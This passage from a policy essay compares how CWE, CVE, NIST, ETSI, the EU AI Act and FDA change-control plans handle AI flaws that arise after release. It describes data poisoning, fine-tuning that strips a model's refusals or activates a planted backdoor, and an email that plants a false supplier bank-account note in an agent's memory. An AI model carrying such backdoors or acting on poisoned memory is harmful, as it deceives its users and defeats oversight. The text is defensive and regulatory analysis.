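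MITRE acknowledges that attacks on AI are still difficult to separate from the weaknesses that make them possible. "Data poisoning", for example, describes what an attacker does. The underlying weakness could be that strangers can label training examples, that nobody checks the labels, or that the finished model relies on an irrelevant mark. The first two are familiar mistakes that a cataloguer could probably file under an existing entry such as "Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity". The third has no obvious place, but MITRE's general approach leaves room for one because it defines weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from code, configuration or data.

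Version 5.0 of the list followed on 28 October. MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) announced 16 new weaknesses and a way to record the phases of an AI system's life in which a weakness arises or can be detected or reduced. That should eventually help to show whether a flaw came from the original training or was learned in use. But MITRE's detailed list of changes records no new member in the AI-specific group, so CWE still has no dedicated entry on poisoning to which the new phases could apply.

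### Standards for updates

Standards bodies have paid more attention to changes after release. NIST's 2025 taxonomy mainly supplies a common vocabulary for attacks and defences, and it doesn't require anyone to test an update. In August 2025 NIST proposed a more practical set of "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. The proposal covered five situations, including one for organisations that use and fine-tune predictive models and two for AI agents, so NIST at least recognised that customers change systems too.

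In May 2025, American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies issued joint guidance on AI data security that concentrated on the data a system learns from. They identified three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually stop resembling its training data. They recommended tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to authenticate changes to trusted data. These measures would help against someone who tampers with stored data, but not against a user who submits dishonest ratings.

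ETSI, a European standards organisation, goes furthest on updates. Its baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, covers a system's life from design to disposal. Developers must treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security tests. Operators must analyse the system's logs for unexpected behaviour over time, including behaviour caused by drift or poisoning. The standard also classes organisations that adapt a model as developers, so a bank that fine-tunes a chatbot takes on a developer's duties.

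The rule on major updates works well for a model that changes twice a year. Adding a drift limit like the one in the Oxford essay would strengthen the standard for a model that changes in small steps every few hours.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals directly with systems that keep learning, but only if they are "high-risk". That category includes systems used for hiring and credit scoring, and some AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Most coding assistants and spam filters fall outside it.

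Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure throughout its life. If the system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring system might rank graduates of one university highly and then learn from the resulting hires that they are the best candidates. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components.

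A provider (the company that develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name) must assess a high-risk system before release, and again after any "substantial modification". The definition amounts to this:

substantial = unplanned, and (affects compliance or changes the intended purpose)

A change is "unplanned" if the provider didn't foresee it in the first assessment. Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A hiring company could therefore plan to retrain its model every month on new applications, state how its performance may change, and release each version without a complete new assessment.

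This rule is ambiguous when an attacker poisons one of the monthly updates, because the provider planned the retraining but not its result. The more natural reading is that the exemption covers only the kinds of change the provider described, so a poisoned version that no longer met the requirements would need a new assessment. But the provider would first have to notice the problem, and an update that looks normal in every planned test would pass under either reading.

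None of this applies yet, so the rules on continued learning have not been tested in practice. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have separate duties. A customer who modifies such a model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this should happen when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning rarely uses that much. Computing power is also a poor guide to danger, since fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can be enough to make a model stop refusing harmful requests. A customer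 who puts the modified model to a high-risk use can still become the provider of a high-risk system, however little computing power the fine-tuning took.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar but more developed approach. Software makers normally need its permission for significant changes to a medical device. Under a law from December 2022, a maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again.

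In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks makers for three documents. The first describes the modifications, which should be specific enough to test. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update. The third, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks.

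The maker of a program that looks for lung disease in X-rays might plan to retrain it when hospitals buy new types of scanner. The protocol could require at least 500 images from each new scanner, a test on 2,000 images not used for training, and a sensitivity no more than one percentage point below that of the version the FDA first authorised. The maker would not release an update that failed the test. If the maker later wanted the program to look for broken ribs too, it would need to submit a new application, because the plan covers only the original purpose.

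The FDA accepted such a plan before the law clearly provided for one. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound pictures of the heart, together with a plan for future modifications.

The FDA's approach is stronger than the ETSI rule on major updates because the maker has to commit to tests and limits before it knows how an update will turn out. It can't lower the standard afterwards to save an update it has paid for. Always comparing updates with the first authorised version also limits the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. Testing under the plan still can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the 2,000 test images. Such a plan would also be hard to prepare for a general chatbot, because its maker can't list everything people will use it for.

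### Who is responsible for memory and fine-tuning?

The approaches differ most in how they treat the time when a flaw appears. The table applies only to systems that the rules in question cover.

| Approach | Flaw complete at release | Flaw learned in use | Flaw that later training activates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Possible for a poisoned checkpoint that people can download | Poor fit, because versions change quickly and hosted services may get no number | Possible, if someone can trace the flaw to the original checkpoint |
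| ETSI standard | Security tests before release | New tests after major updates, and analysis of logs | Whoever adapts the model takes on a developer's duties |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assessment before release | Duties on feedback loops and poisoning; planned changes need no new assessment | New assessment if the change is substantial |
| FDA change control plan | Review before authorisation | Tests agreed in advance for each planned update | The same tests, if the plan covers that training |

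Some of these schemes hold customers responsible for the models they fine-tune, but those customers often can't find the flaw. Suppose a stranger prepares a model to lose its safeguards when it is fine-tuned, as Gloaguen and colleagues did with Llama, and a hospital then fine-tunes it. A rule that holds whoever modifies a model responsible would apply to the hospital, because its change activated the flaw. Yet the hospital's data were harmless, and the stranger who published the model may be anonymous. The website that hosts the model is perhaps best placed to warn everyone else who downloaded it. A CVE record would be useful if the hospital could report the problem without having to prove how the flaw got there.

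None of these rules, standards or laws clearly assigns responsibility for an agent's memory. The AI Act doesn't mention agent memory, but its definition of an AI system refers to adaptiveness after deployment, so a regulator could reasonably treat an agent with a growing memory as one that continues to learn. In a high-risk use, the provider would then have to control feedback loops in the memory as well as in the weights. A regulator could also treat the saved notes as just the user's data. ETSI's requirement to analyse logs would apply to whoever operates the agent, but that analysis could miss a false note about a supplier's bank account because it looks like any other note.

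In the bank account example, the stranger wrote the claim, the agent saved it, the user's company approved the payment, and the vendor designed the memory so that content from emails could be saved to it. Only the vendor can change that design for every customer, so it makes sense for the vendor to be responsible for what may enter the memory and how the agent labels it. The customer is better placed to judge whether the supplier has changed banks.
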